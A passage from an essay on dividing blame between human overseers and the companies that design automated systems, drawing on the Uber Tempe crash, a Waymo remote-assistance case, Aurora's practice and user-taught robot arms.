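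The best-known candidate is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had listed the driver's distraction first among the causes, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the lapses of attention that automation encourages. The aircraft experiment had shown 25 years before the crash that such lapses are predictable.

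The obvious reply is that this driver did have control, because the car had a working brake and the driver's job was to watch the road. If overseers could never be at fault, they would have less reason to pay attention. If there were no overseers, sometimes nobody would be able to stop the machine.

I think this reply works against the claim that overseers are always scapegoats, but it leaves Elish's main complaint standing.

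The company decided to put one person alone, for hours at a time, in a car where she rarely had to intervene, and it was far better placed than she was to predict the result.

The four conditions for effective oversight help divide the blame. An overseer who had the information, the time and a working control but ignored the danger deserves some of the blame. If one of those three was missing, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. The Waymo agent in Michigan had a working control and a simple question, so a careless answer would be partly the agent's fault. But Waymo chose to let a single "No" send a car past a stopped school bus, and the investigation may find that the agent's view was poor. Aurora's stated practice is sensible. When one of its remote staff makes a mistake, the company investigates how it happened and may change the tools or the procedure.

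Blame is harder to divide when the user has also taught the robot. Baraka and colleagues suggest borrowing from online content moderation, where the engineer's design is treated as the platform and the user's teaching as the content. A manufacturer could block some lessons, such as how to use a weapon, while others would need human judgement. On this view, a user who teaches a robot arm to swing mugs past a high chair is responsible for that lesson, while the manufacturer is responsible for making an arm that could swing them hard enough to injure a child.

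The manufacturer may still point out that she approved the policy and was in the room when the accident happened. That would be a fair defence if it had told her to stand beside the arm and watch it, but it can hardly blame her for not watching if it sold her the arm to shelve mugs while she cooks.
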